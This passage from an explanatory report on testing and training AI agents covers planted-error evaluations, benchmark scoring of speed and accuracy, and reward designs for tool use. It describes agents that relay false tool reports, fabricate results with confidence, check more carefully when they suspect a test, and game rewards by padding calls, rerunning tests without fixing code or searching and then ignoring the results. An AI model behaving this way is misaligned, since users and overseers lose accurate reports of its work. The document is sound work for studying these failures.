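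The clean control should be the same task with only the fault removed. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that does this for tool results by changing only one response. The tools' wording should also match normal use. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation again, the agent reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76. If a test included a helpful cue that the real software lacked, the agent would look more careful than it is in normal use.

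### Scoring detection, needless checks and damage

*Detection* is the share of planted errors that the agent finds and acts on before they do harm. A doubtful remark in its reasoning shouldn't count, since Yang and colleagues' agents often wrote one and then passed the falsehood on. A drop in stated confidence shouldn't count either. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents lowered their confidence when a warning flagged a suspect result, but when warnings were the only protection, the risk of a wrong answer stayed near the 24.6% the researchers measured with no protection. For each miss, it helps to record whether the agent never saw the evidence, saw it too late, or saw it in time and ignored it.

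The clean runs are used to measure *needless checks*. A check that passes may still have been worth making, so the count should include only calls that repeat what the agent has already established, and false alarms that lead it to reject a correct fact or redo sound work. False alarms may do little harm beyond the lost time. When Cuadron and Gupta told two models at random that correct work had failed, about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left the work correct.

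*Final damage* is whatever is still wrong when the run ends, such as a limit that is still 30 seconds or a false claim in the closing message. An honest report that the agent couldn't confirm the change is much less harmful than a confident false one. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in confident fabrication, and the rate depended more on the type of fault than on the model. An agent that does well with renamed settings may therefore do badly with false test reports, so each type of fault needs its own score.

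Planted errors are far more common in the test than real errors are at work, so comparing agents requires weighting their scores by the real error rate. Suppose a cautious agent spends 3 minutes on checks per run and misses 2% of planted errors, while a quick one spends half a minute and misses 40%. Each missed error adds an hour. If 5% of real tasks contain such an error, the cautious agent averages about 3.1 minutes per task, including the time lost to missed errors, and the quick one 1.7. If 20% do, the averages are 3.2 and 5.3. The cautious agent is better only when more than about 11% of tasks contain an error.

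A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of a low miss rate. By the 3/*p* rule for clean runs, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10% after 30 trials with no misses, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials. The trials should differ from one another, because repeating the same one adds little. In 78 of 89 cases that He and colleagues ran more than once with the same model, the evidence arrived at the same stage every time, whether before the agent relied on the false fact, afterwards or never.

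### Agents that recognise a test

If a planted error looks artificial, the agent may suspect a test and check more than it normally would. Smyth and colleagues tried to prevent this by using neutral requests, avoiding test-like wording and running most of the models in software supplied by the models' developers. Another approach is to start from real work. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues recorded sessions, then has a model compare the results with genuine sessions to see whether the continuation made them look less real. Someone testing a coding agent could similarly save a real run partway through, add a fault, and let the agent continue.

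A tester can also search the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. *Trilemma* (2026) counts an agent as suspicious if it treats the situation as constructed, for example by mentioning a grader or calling the people in it fictional. Using the word "evaluate" isn't enough. Comparing miss rates with and without the suspicious runs gives a rough idea of how much recognizing the test affects the results, though an agent may suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

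If agents are more careful when they recognize that they are being tested, the test underestimates how often they miss errors. A poor result would still be a reason for concern, but a good one might not carry over to ordinary work.

### Checks that could reveal nothing

An agent may also check something it already knows, for reasons unrelated to the risk of error. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) gave a DeepSeek model a simulated door, a list showing which key currently worked, and the option of inspecting a key before using it. Yin's instructions to the model included the fact that an inspection would only repeat what was on the list.

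With no earlier conversation, the model inspected the key first in 14 of 48 sessions. When the same task followed a short exchange in which the user wrote that penguins are birds and the assistant replied "Understood", the model inspected the key first in none of 48 sessions. Each matched pair of sessions used the same key, and the model opened the door in every session. In three of the 14 sessions with an inspection, the model named the working key before inspecting it.

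The order of the tools also mattered. In a follow-up where either of two keys would open the door, the model inspected first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was listed first. Yin later asked twice for the reasons behind each of four of these runs. The replies mentioned caution or the list of keys, but never the order of the tools.

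A score for needless checks should therefore come from several versions of each task, with the tools in different orders and with or without unrelated conversation beforehand. Testers should also check whether the test software itself causes failures. In another of Yin's follow-ups, the model tried to inspect two keys at once in 12 of 48 sessions, and a rule allowing one call at a time ended those sessions before the door could open. A tester who looked only at the completion rate would have blamed the model for failures that the rule caused.

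The experiments used one model with its reasoning switched off, and the inspections it skipped couldn't have revealed anything, so skipping them did no harm. The experiments don't show whether an unrelated remark would also make an agent skip a check that matters. Sometimes listing the wrong key, an error only an inspection would reveal, would turn Yin's task into a planted-error test and answer that question.

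## What benchmarks reward when they score speed

Planting errors takes work, so most people who choose an agent rely on published scores. Some of those scores give credit for speed, measured in actions, steps or money. Whether the credit goes to skill or to neglect depends on three details:

- *What counts as an action.* If looking something up costs as much as changing it, the score discourages looking.
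- *What an unseen error costs.* An agent that guesses wrong and stops may lose no more than one that admits it couldn't find the answer.
- *Whether anyone examines the evidence.* A score based only on final answers can't separate a lucky guess from a grounded one.

You can audit a score by calculating what it would give to two invented agents, one that checks and one that guesses.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

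ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games mentioned earlier, scores *action efficiency*, which compares the number of actions an agent needs with a human baseline. Players receive no instructions, so they must work out the rules and the goal by making moves. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives three reasons for counting moves: the count penalises an agent that blindly tries everything, fewer moves mean less exposure to danger where a wrong move can do harm, and the count allows a direct comparison between AI and people.

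If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the agent takes *a*, the agent's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²).

Matching the human baseline scores 100%, taking twice as many moves scores 25%, and taking ten times as many scores 1%. If the ratio of human moves to agent moves weren't squared, taking twice as many would score 50%, which the designers thought too generous. The 1% is mostly theoretical, because the paper says official runs stop at five times the human count, where a level scores 4%. An unfinished level scores zero.

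The baseline comes from people playing the game for the first time. According to ARC Prize's current documentation, it is the median number of moves among players who finished the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game, an agent that finishes only the first four can't score above 66.7%, however few moves it makes.

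The cap of 1.15 keeps one level from dominating the score. Without it, an agent that found a two-move exploit in a level that takes people twenty moves would score 10,000% on that level. The paper's equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow up to 132%, but the documentation gives a maximum of 115%, which implies squaring first. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, also squares before capping.

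An agent reaches the score cap with about 7% fewer moves than the median-player baseline. Cutting its moves by half earns nothing more, so the formula gives it little reason to skip exploration after that point. The cap also hides differences between fast agents, so *VISTA* reports total actions alongside the score.

The benchmark counts only moves that affect the game, so an agent can reason, use tools and simulate its next ten moves without adding to its count. In one setup where GPT-6 Astra could run code, it wrote a program that checked its predictions against what it saw on the screen, and these checks didn't count as moves.

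### Why Astra's low count is good evidence of skill

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%. Astra has since scored 98.6% at its maximum effort setting. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

Those figures come from runs in which the software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. With simpler software that carried forward only the notes Astra chose to keep, the model scored 62.7%. The notes are useful evidence because anyone can read them. They describe each game in Astra's own compact code, listing where objects are, which control moves which part, and the order in which steps must happen. An agent that was guessing would have had no such rules to write down. However, the notes are only indirect evidence about the higher-scoring runs,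 because the reasoning in those runs isn't visible.

The low counts are good evidence even without the notes, because a level ends only when the player wins it, and an agent can't end it by claiming to have won. If the agent is wrong about a rule, its next move doesn't do what it expected, and that failed move still counts. In the upload example, the second agent could end the task by declaring it done, so its wrong guess would not have added to its four calls.

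Luck is also a poor explanation for winning a level, because ARC Prize's threshold was that random play should win no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although it allowed easier first levels.

However, the formula favours agents that gamble. Suppose the baseline is 10 moves. An agent that always takes 20 scores 25%. Another agent guesses the rule at once, so it finishes in 10 moves half the time and needs 30 the other half. It averages 20 moves too, but scores 56%. This bias can't account for Astra's result, because an agent that gambled would fall behind the baseline on many levels, and Astra did so on very few.

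The comparison with people slightly favors Astra. According to ARC Prize, the human players received a fee for attending and $5 for each game they solved, so they had little reason to save moves. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games, which have fixed rules and definite endings, are unlike the open-ended real world. The result shows that Astra learns such games very efficiently, but not whether it checks its work when nothing on the screen would reveal a mistake.

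### The same formula when errors go unseen

Now suppose the task is to give a single answer, such as the date a contract expires, and nothing tells the agent whether its answer is right. The human baseline is 10 actions, and a wrong answer scores zero. One agent checks its sources, takes 20 actions and is right 95% of the time. The other guesses after 10 actions and is right 50% of the time. Their average scores under ARC-AGI-3's formula are

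0.95 × (10 / 20)² ≈ 0.24 for the agent that checks, and

0.50 × (10 / 10)² = 0.50 for the agent that guesses.

The guessing agent makes ten times as many errors as the other agent but scores twice as high. The other agent can't catch up by being more careful, because with 20 actions it would score only 0.25 even if it were right every time. The guessing agent would stay ahead until its accuracy fell below 24%.

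The same formula made Astra's result convincing, but in the games a wrong guess leads to more moves, whereas here it ends the run. A developer who used this score as a training reward would teach the agent to guess.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies the same formula to another benchmark, AGI Maze, but replaces the human baseline with 70% of the step limit, which the paper calls a pragmatic threshold. An agent that reaches its target on the last permitted step scores 49%, however many steps a person would have needed. The formula probably still suits the task, since an agent that hasn't reached the target has to keep taking steps. In legal research or customer service, though, it would reward an agent for guessing.

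### Path length in robot navigation

ARC-AGI-3's designers took their inspiration from an older measure for robots that find their way through buildings. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, called it *success weighted by path length*, or SPL. For a single attempt, it is

SPL = S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ),

where *S* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *ℓ* is the length of the shortest route and *p* is the length of the route the robot took. A robot that takes the best route but succeeds only half the time averages 0.5. So does a robot that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary.

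Anderson and colleagues also required the robot to signal that it was done, which tests whether it can recognise when it has reached the goal. Some earlier tests had counted an attempt as a success as soon as the robot came close to the goal, so it could pass by chance. Agents on office tasks already end their runs with a similar signal, but a bare "done" is weaker evidence there because an agent that is guessing can say it too.

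SPL penalizes only distance. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists as a known issue that a robot can turn on the spot without penalty, and *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) describes the same problem with pausing. This is a flaw if the aim is to save time or battery power, but an advantage if the aim is to avoid discouraging checks, because a robot can stop and look around without losing points.

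A check that requires travel lowers a robot's SPL score, especially on short routes. If a robot goes two metres out of its way to make sure it has the right room, its score falls by half on a two-metre route but by only about 9% on a twenty-metre route. *ObjectNav Revisited* therefore warns against comparing SPL between sets of routes with very different lengths.

If the two invented agents' actions were metres travelled, the one that guesses would still score higher on SPL, but only slightly (0.50 against 0.475 for the one that checks), because SPL doesn't square the ratio.

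### Steps on a computer desktop

Slowness is a legitimate complaint about agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) describe an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job they expected a beginner to finish in under 30 seconds. Another agent took 100 steps and still failed to make Bing the default search engine. It repeatedly chose a sensible action but clicked in the wrong place, and 72 of its steps were part of such loops. One loop took 27 minutes and cost $8.47.

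These were wasted steps by any standard, and a score that ignored them would miss something users care about. Abhyankar and colleagues' solution was to write down the shortest sequence of actions they could find for each of 369 tasks and compare agents with it. Their *weighted efficiency score* (WES) has two parts. The first gives each successful task the ratio of human steps to agent steps, gives each failed task zero, and averages over all tasks. The second is a penalty for slow failures:

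WES = (average of r × t_human / t_agent) × (1 − t_fail / S).

Here *r* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *t_fail* is the average number of steps on failed tasks, and *S* is the agent's step limit.

The first part allows no steps for checking. Its baseline is the minimum number of steps for someone who already knows what to do, while ARC-AGI-3's baseline includes the exploring that first-time players had to do. For tasks in the image editor GIMP, the minimum averages 2.8 steps. On a task of that length, one extra step to confirm the result would cut the score by about a quarter.

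The penalty favours an agent that fails quickly, as Abhyankar and colleagues intended. This makes sense when the agent gives up and says so. But the penalty equally favours an agent that does the wrong thing in three steps and reports success, so a careless guess scores higher than a long, honest attempt that also fails.

The penalty also does not depend on how many tasks the agent failed. If an agent solved 99 tasks out of 100 and used up its step limit on the last, *t_fail* would equal *S* and its overall score would be zero. An agent that solved only half of the tasks, but failed the others quickly, would score higher.

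The most accurate agent Abhyankar and colleagues analysed, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, succeeded on 41.4% of tasks and had a WES of 15.6%. The score fell to 9.6% when actions that could share one look at the screen were counted as a single step. They conclude that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as required. These multiples are the success rate divided by each of the two scores, so they reflect the penalty for slow failures as well as extra steps.

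The agents are also old, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that reported success rates for several newer models are above the human rate on a version of the same tasks. With fewer failures to average, the penalty could depend on a handful of tasks.

With a 50-step limit, the invented agent that checks would have a WES of 0.285, and the one that guesses would have 0.40.

### Cost per task and a yes-or-no verdict

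Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, added per-task measures to its Intelligence Index in June. Its charts plot each model's score against its average cost per task and mark the *Pareto frontier*, the models that no other model beats on both. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol roughly matches GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task.

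A chart like this shows speed without rewarding it. Both invented agents would be on the frontier, one because it is cheaper and the other because it is more accurate. Readers can see that the cheaper agent is wrong half the time and decide whether that matters.

Cost is a poor guide to how much an agent checked. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, it lowered the main prices by 20% and cut the price of rereading stored text from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. An agent that rereads its history at every step would have become cheaper to run even if it made the same calls.

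The tests behind the success axis also limit what it can show. If a test grades only the final answer, a lucky guess moves a model up the chart as much as a careful answer does.

*Agent Efficiency*, a commercial measure from Galileo, goes further. It rates a session efficient if the agent resolves every request with no redundant tool calls or questions, communicates concisely and takes the fewest steps needed, and inefficient otherwise. The definition has no criterion for evidence, so both four-call agents in the upload example might pass. An agent that added the one-minute test upload might fail if the upload succeeded and the judge therefore considered it redundant. The rating could help a company find agents that ask customers the same question twice, but the company would need a second measure to check whether the answers were right and supported.

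This is how the two invented agents fare under each measure that produces a number:

| Measure | Checks: 20 actions, 95% right | Guesses: 10 actions, 50% right |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3's formula | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Success weighted by path length | 0.475 | 0.50 |
| Weighted efficiency score, limit of 50 steps | 0.285 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy and cost, reported separately | 95%, 20 actions | 50%, 10 actions |
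| Actions per right answer | 21.1 | 20.0 |

Dividing cost by the number of right answers, as in the last row, counts a wrong answer only as wasted effort. This is fair only if someone notices the error at once and throws the answer away.

### Charging for guesses

A score can also take points away for wrong answers, as in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, written with the help of an automated question writer. The models have no tools. They are told that they should answer only if confident and that declining is better than being wrong.

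A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining scores zero, as does a partly correct answer. The total, scaled to run from −100 to 100, is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a model should always guess, because a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer. Here, a wrong answer loses a point, so a model with a chance *q* of being right gains q − (1 − q) points on average by answering. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only when *q* is above 50%. On this scale, the invented agent that checks would score 90 and the one that guesses would score 0.

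The best of the 36 models in the original test, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8. GPT-5 at high effort answered more questions correctly, 39% against 36%, but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest and scored below zero. A model that declined every question would have come fourth, so the score needs to be reported alongside accuracy. No real model came close to declining every question.

Jackson and colleagues also report what they call the *hallucination rate*:

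wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined).

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model got wrong out of all those it didn't answer fully correctly, or roughly how often it guesses when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that the lowest rate in late 2026 was 4%, shared by Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

The rate can mislead on its own. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model that knows little can have a low rate because it declines most questions. Suppose one model knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, while another knows 20% and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest. The first model's rate is 50% and the second's is 10%, but the second gives more wrong answers overall, 8% of all questions compared with 5%.

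The overall score can also hide guessing. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference means it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. It leads because it answers more questions correctly, even though it guesses far more readily than the two Gemini models.

The rate gives someone judging an agent a useful warning about what the model will do when it lacks a fact. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low rates may suit work with tools, because a model that recognises gaps in its knowledge can look up the missing facts. They didn't test this, and the calculator experiments described earlier give reason to doubt it, because models often failed to call a tool even when their internal activity indicated that they needed one.

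The penalty for an error is also fixed. A model that followed the incentive perfectly would answer whenever it was 51% sure. If a wrong answer loses *k* times what a right one gains, guessing is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above *k* / (1 + *k*), which is 90% when *k* is 9. Many agents can also check their answers, which these models could not do, and a quick check can be worthwhile at a far lower chance of error.

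### Charging for ignored evidence

AA-Omniscience provides no tools, so it can't show whether an agent would use one properly. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) has 750 tasks that require a tool and 250 that don't, from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. In the tasks that require one, the tool returns a value that differs from the one a model would probably remember. If the model gives the remembered value, it either skipped the tool or ignored the result. In the other 250 tasks, the model has the same tools but should answer directly, so calling one counts against it.

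Each response gets one label. When a tool was necessary, the model used it properly, skipped it, ignored its result or invented details that the result didn't contain. A fixed set of rules and two AI judges vote on the label. These are the shares for five of the 19 models:

| Model | Used the tool properly | Skipped it | Ignored the result | Called a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
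| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 98.4% |

Grok-4.3 had the best result, but its lead over the next two models is small enough to be mostly chance. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B failed more often by skipping the tool than by ignoring its result.

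The last row shows why a count of calls is unhelpful. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on nearly every question that didn't need one, but failed to call it on a fifth of those that did. When it called the tool, it often ignored the result. Size doesn't explain the needless calls, since Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are about equally large but make them at different rates.

Ignored results were much more common in finance than in cybersecurity. In a conference poster, Soni gives medians of 12.24% for finance and 0.68% for cybersecurity, leaving out the two Llama models. The finance questions ask for figures such as share prices, where a remembered number looks just as plausible as the one the tool returns. Both medians come from the fixed rules alone, which sometimes miss a correct answer that is worded differently.

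The test assumes that the tool is right. That is reasonable for a share price, which changes daily, but a model that accepts anything a tool returns will also do well. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues described earlier, the tools returned falsehoods, and models failed if they repeated them. An agent has to pass both kinds of test before you can conclude that it weighs evidence. ToolFailBench also tests only a single decision about whether to call a tool, so it can't show whether an agent stops too early in a long run.

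### Combining speed with evidence

The simplest approach is to report speed and accuracy separately, as the cost charts do. ARC Prize also plots cost against score, and its figures for Astra show that a model can score higher while costing less. With the software that kept only Astra's own notes, the maximum effort setting gave both the highest score, 62.7%, and the lowest cost, $26,098. With no reasoning, Astra scored 35.2% and cost $49,791. In the search comparison described earlier, the most accurate agent also made the fewest searches. A formula with a fixed trade-off between speed and accuracy would hide such cases.

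Reporting speed separately from other results lets readers decide how much weight to give it, but a benchmark still needs a measure of grounding, such as the share of answers that the agent supported with evidence from its run, or the share of claims in its closing messages that no result supports.

A stricter method counts actions only in runs that were both correct and grounded. Suppose that, out of 100 answers each, the invented agent that checks produces 90 that are correct and grounded, at 20 actions each, and the one that guesses produces 5, at 10 actions each. The benchmark has to report both the number of such answers and the actions per answer, because reporting only the actions would make the guessing agent look twice as efficient based on five answers.

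Those five answers could also come from the easiest tasks, so a fair cost comparison uses only the tasks on which both agents produced a good answer. Successful and failed runs have to be compared within a task for the same reason.

Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule to success in its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. The benchmark has 120 private tasks, and the graders check each document against its sources. A document with a material hallucination receives no credit even if it meets every other requirement, just as an unsupported statement would hurt an otherwise excellent court filing. Checking documents this way takes more effort than grading a final answer, because someone has to supply the sources and three AI or human judges have to review the work.

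The third method puts a price on errors. If *n* is the average number of actions, *e* the share of wrong answers and *L* the loss from a wrong answer, measured in actions, the full cost of a task is

n + e × L.

The average is 20 + 0.05*L* for the agent that checks and 10 + 0.5*L* for the one that guesses, and the two are equal when *L* is about 22. If an action takes a minute and an error loses an hour, the agent that checks averages 23 minutes and the one that guesses averages 40, so checking is clearly better. If an error loses only ten minutes, the averages are 20.5 and 15 minutes, and guessing is the sensible choice.

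Scoring each error by the loss it causes is the best method for choosing an agent for a particular job, because it extends the reasoning behind the break-even error rate from single checks to whole runs. It requires an estimate of the loss, but a rough one is often enough. Here, anyone sure that an error loses more than half an hour can pick the agent that checks.

A public leaderboard can't set a penalty for wrong answers that suits every user, since the same wrong date might waste a minute of one user's time and get another sued. It can publish the cost per task and the shares of answers that were right, wrong and declined, so that users can apply their own penalties. Declined answers need their own column because an agent that says it couldn't confirm something usually does much less harm than one that gives a wrong answer without warning.

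## Saving calls without losing checks

Developers can also build a trade-off between speed and accuracy into an agent's training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a formula gives each attempt a score called a *reward*, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the formula lowers the score for each call, the model learns to make fewer calls, and the size of the penalty determines which checks it gives up.

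Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and each call subtracts 0.05. A check that takes one call and prevents an error 3% of the time adds 0.03 on average but subtracts 0.05, so training removes it. Under this penalty, an error counts the same as 20 wasted calls. For a user who loses as much from an error as from 100 calls, the same check saves the equivalent of three calls on average and uses only one. Training therefore removes checks that prevent an error between 1% and 5% of the time, which this user would want to keep.

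The agent could skip these checks without being overconfident. If it knew its error rate exactly and still skipped them, comparing its stated confidence with its success rate wouldn't expose the problem.

### Charging for every call

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, introduced a training method called OTC, which multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks as calls increase. In the simpler of its two versions, the factor after *m* calls is

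cos(πm / (2m + c)),

where *c* is a constant that the researchers set to the maximum number of calls. If *c* is 4, a correct answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.5 with four. A wrong answer earns nothing. The researchers also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them, and found that the model could then earn more by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

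Multiplying prevents that, but it can still discourage useful checks. If a model is right 80% of the time after one call and 95% of the time after two, its average reward falls from 0.69 to 0.67 when it makes the second call. The second call would have to raise its accuracy to 98% to keep the reward from falling.

The other version of OTC compares the number of calls in each correct attempt with the fewest used in any correct attempt at the same question. Once the model has made one lucky guess without searching, every later correct attempt that includes a search earns less.

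Wang and colleagues also proposed a measure, *tool productivity*, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. It is the inverse of actions per right answer, which favoured the invented agent that guesses over the one that checks. These are the results of the simpler version on general-knowledge questions, compared with the search agent Search-R1:

| Model | Training | Right answers | Searches per question | Tool productivity |
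|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | 44.9% | 3.28 | 0.136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OTC | 44.6% | 1.04 | 0.429 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Search-R1 | 40.3% | 1.74 | 0.232 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | OTC | 35.5% | 1.01 | 0.351 |

OTC removed two thirds of the larger model's searches with almost no loss of accuracy. The smaller model's tool productivity rose by 51%, but its accuracy fell by nearly five percentage points. The other version of OTC made the smaller model more accurate, so the penalty doesn't always reduce accuracy. The researchers had also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when necessary, which may explain some of the reduction in searches.

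All of these tests used short factual questions or competition mathematics, where a call helps find the answer. None required an agent to change something and confirm that the change worked, so the results can't show whether OTC preserves that kind of check.

Two later papers tested OTC again with mixed results. *AdaTIR* (2026) allowed a small model one call per problem and found that OTC consistently lowered accuracy, in one case by 14.2%. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3.5. On GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks with several tools, OTC cut calls by 39% to 50% with no loss of accuracy. But on HotpotQA, whose questions link several facts, the smallest model's calls fell from 2.89 to 0.77 per question and its accuracy from 45.2% to 30.6%. The largest model eventually averaged only 0.01 calls per attempt, so the researchers had to evaluate an earlier version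 of it. Both papers proposed rival methods and used their own reconstructions of OTC, so OTC may be able to perform better than their results show.

### Charging only for unnecessary calls

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found in *SAAS* that a fixed penalty for searching failed. Their agent became less accurate than one trained without the penalty, and its training collapsed around step 250. They concluded that the penalty should depend on whether the model needs to search, which changes as it learns. The share of questions their model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

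Their method, SAAS, therefore repeats a tool-necessity test throughout training. The model attempts each question several times with search switched off and several times with it on, and the results determine the charge. If *N* is the number of searches in an attempt and α is the price of one search, the charges are:

| Result of the attempts | Charge |
|---|---|
| At least two correct answers without search | α × N |
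| None correct without search, at least one correct with it | α × (N − the fewest searches in any correct attempt) |
| Anything else | None |

The penalty for searching applies only to fully correct answers, and only after accuracy has stopped improving under a reward for accuracy alone. When the researchers penalized searches from the start instead, average accuracy across seven sets of questions fell from 45.8% to 40.9%, although searches per question fell only from 1.13 to 0.95.

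With the full method, a 3-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the best competing agent (45.8% against 43.6%) and made 40% fewer searches. A 7-billion model made less than half as many searches as the best competitor but was slightly less accurate (48.7% against 49.8%). On one set of general-knowledge questions, it trailed by 8.2 points.

SAAS is more selective than OTC, but its standard for skipping a search is still low. Two correct answers are enough, even if all the other attempts were wrong. A model that only sometimes guesses correctly is therefore penalized for every search, including one that would confirm its guess. As with OTC, the tests covered only factual questions. They show that the agent can find answers with fewer searches, but they didn't measure whether it still verifies its own work.

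### Charging for missing evidence

CARE-PO, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, also charges the agent for evidence it failed to gather. Before training, an AI judge reads a successful run for each task, estimates how many calls the task needs, and lists the evidence those calls should produce. The cost of an attempt is then

u = calls / budget + (1 − share of the listed evidence found),

with repeated calls counted twice. A correct answer earns

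1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u)),

where γ sets how steeply the reward falls as the cost rises. If γ is 1, an agent that finds all the evidence with half the budget earns 1.23, while one that guesses correctly without any calls earns 1. An agent that finds all the evidence but uses the whole budget also earns 1, so a lucky guess can still score as well as a careful run.

On GAIA, the largest model's success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4% while its calls fell by half. Much of the saving came from cutting wasted calls. For the 9-billion-parameter model, more than half of the saving came from runs that had previously used all 20 allowed calls, nearly all of which had ended in a wrong answer.

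But the AI judge classed 21% of the calls that training removed from this model as necessary. The judge's standard was too lenient about removing checks, because it treated verifying an already confirmed result as a call that added nothing. The true share of useful calls lost may therefore have been higher. It is also unclear whether penalizing missing evidence protects accuracy. When the researchers dropped that penalty, the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate barely changed (39.6% against 39.8%), though they kept a separate partial reward for evidence found in failed runs.

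### Paying for effort

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, paid for calls instead of charging for them. They wanted an agent that would keep rewording its searches when a search engine missed the right page because of an unfamiliar name or alias. An AI judge grades each answer *y* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The answer earns 0.9*y*, plus a bonus for *N* calls of

min(0.005N, 0.15) × 0.9y.

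The bonus stops growing at 30 calls, where it adds 0.135 to the reward for a fully correct answer. Partly correct answers also get a bonus, but wrong answers don't. More calls can't make up for a worse answer, because an answer graded 0.75 earns at most 0.78 with the bonus.

The trained model beat its starting point by 2.1 to 8.7 percentage points on three sets of difficult search questions. But Nong and colleagues never trained a version without the bonus, so their results don't show how much it helped. They also gave the model more room for its working history and removed old search results from that history, and both changes raised accuracy. With old results removed, the final agent averaged 54.9 calls per question, well past the point where the bonus stops.

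These questions require persistence, but a call adds the same bonus whether it tries another search or verifies the answer. The bonus also gives an agent that has already found and confirmed the answer a small incentive to keep making calls until it reaches 30. A penalty for repeated content limits this padding, since one repetition cancels the bonus from 11 calls.

### Calls made for show

Rewarding tool calls without a proper limit can go badly wrong. In Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), *One Policy Is Enough*, a model answered chemistry questions by chaining tools, such as looking up a compound's identification number and then using it to find the molecular weight. Each question came with a reference list of required calls, 3.15 on average. One reward tested was *recall*, the share of listed calls that the model made, with no penalty for extra calls.

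The model learned to call nearly everything, making 98% of the listed calls. It averaged 18.33 calls per question, half of them repeats. In 97% of its attempts, it used up its allowance without giving an answer.

The remedy was to include *precision*, the share of the model's calls that were on the list. The reward became the F1 score,

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only when both are high. The model then averaged 3.06 calls, rarely repeated itself and always finished. Its recall fell to 90%, so it did miss some necessary calls. This reward also penalises any check that isn't on the list. It would teach an agent to verify its work only if the people who wrote the list had included the verification.

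Coding agents can similarly appear to test their work properly when they don't. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent for completing each stage of its work, based partly on an AI judge's assessment. If a stage required repeated attempts to fix and retest the code, the agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything.

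The researchers added automatic rules that detect consecutive repeats, commands that do nothing and similar tricks. A call that breaks a rule receives a reward of −1 or lower, even if the run succeeds. A call that obeys the rules earns no extra reward, so the agent gains nothing just by making more calls. With these penalties, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 56.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, up from 49.4% without them, and made about 16% fewer calls.

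Of the training methods here, this one has the most relevant test, because fixing a bug often requires checking the fix. The result suggests that removing fake checks can both save calls and improve the work. However, the rules recognise only certain patterns, so an agent might escape them by slightly varying a pointless command.

Search agents can make calls without using the results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls this *tool-call hacking*. If training rewards only the correct format and a correct final answer, an agent can search, ignore the results and answer from memory. Its log then contains many sources that did not influence the answer.

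Their remedy has three parts:

- After every tool result, the agent has to state whether the result was helpful and cite the passages it used. It loses reward if it cites a passage that wasn't in the result.
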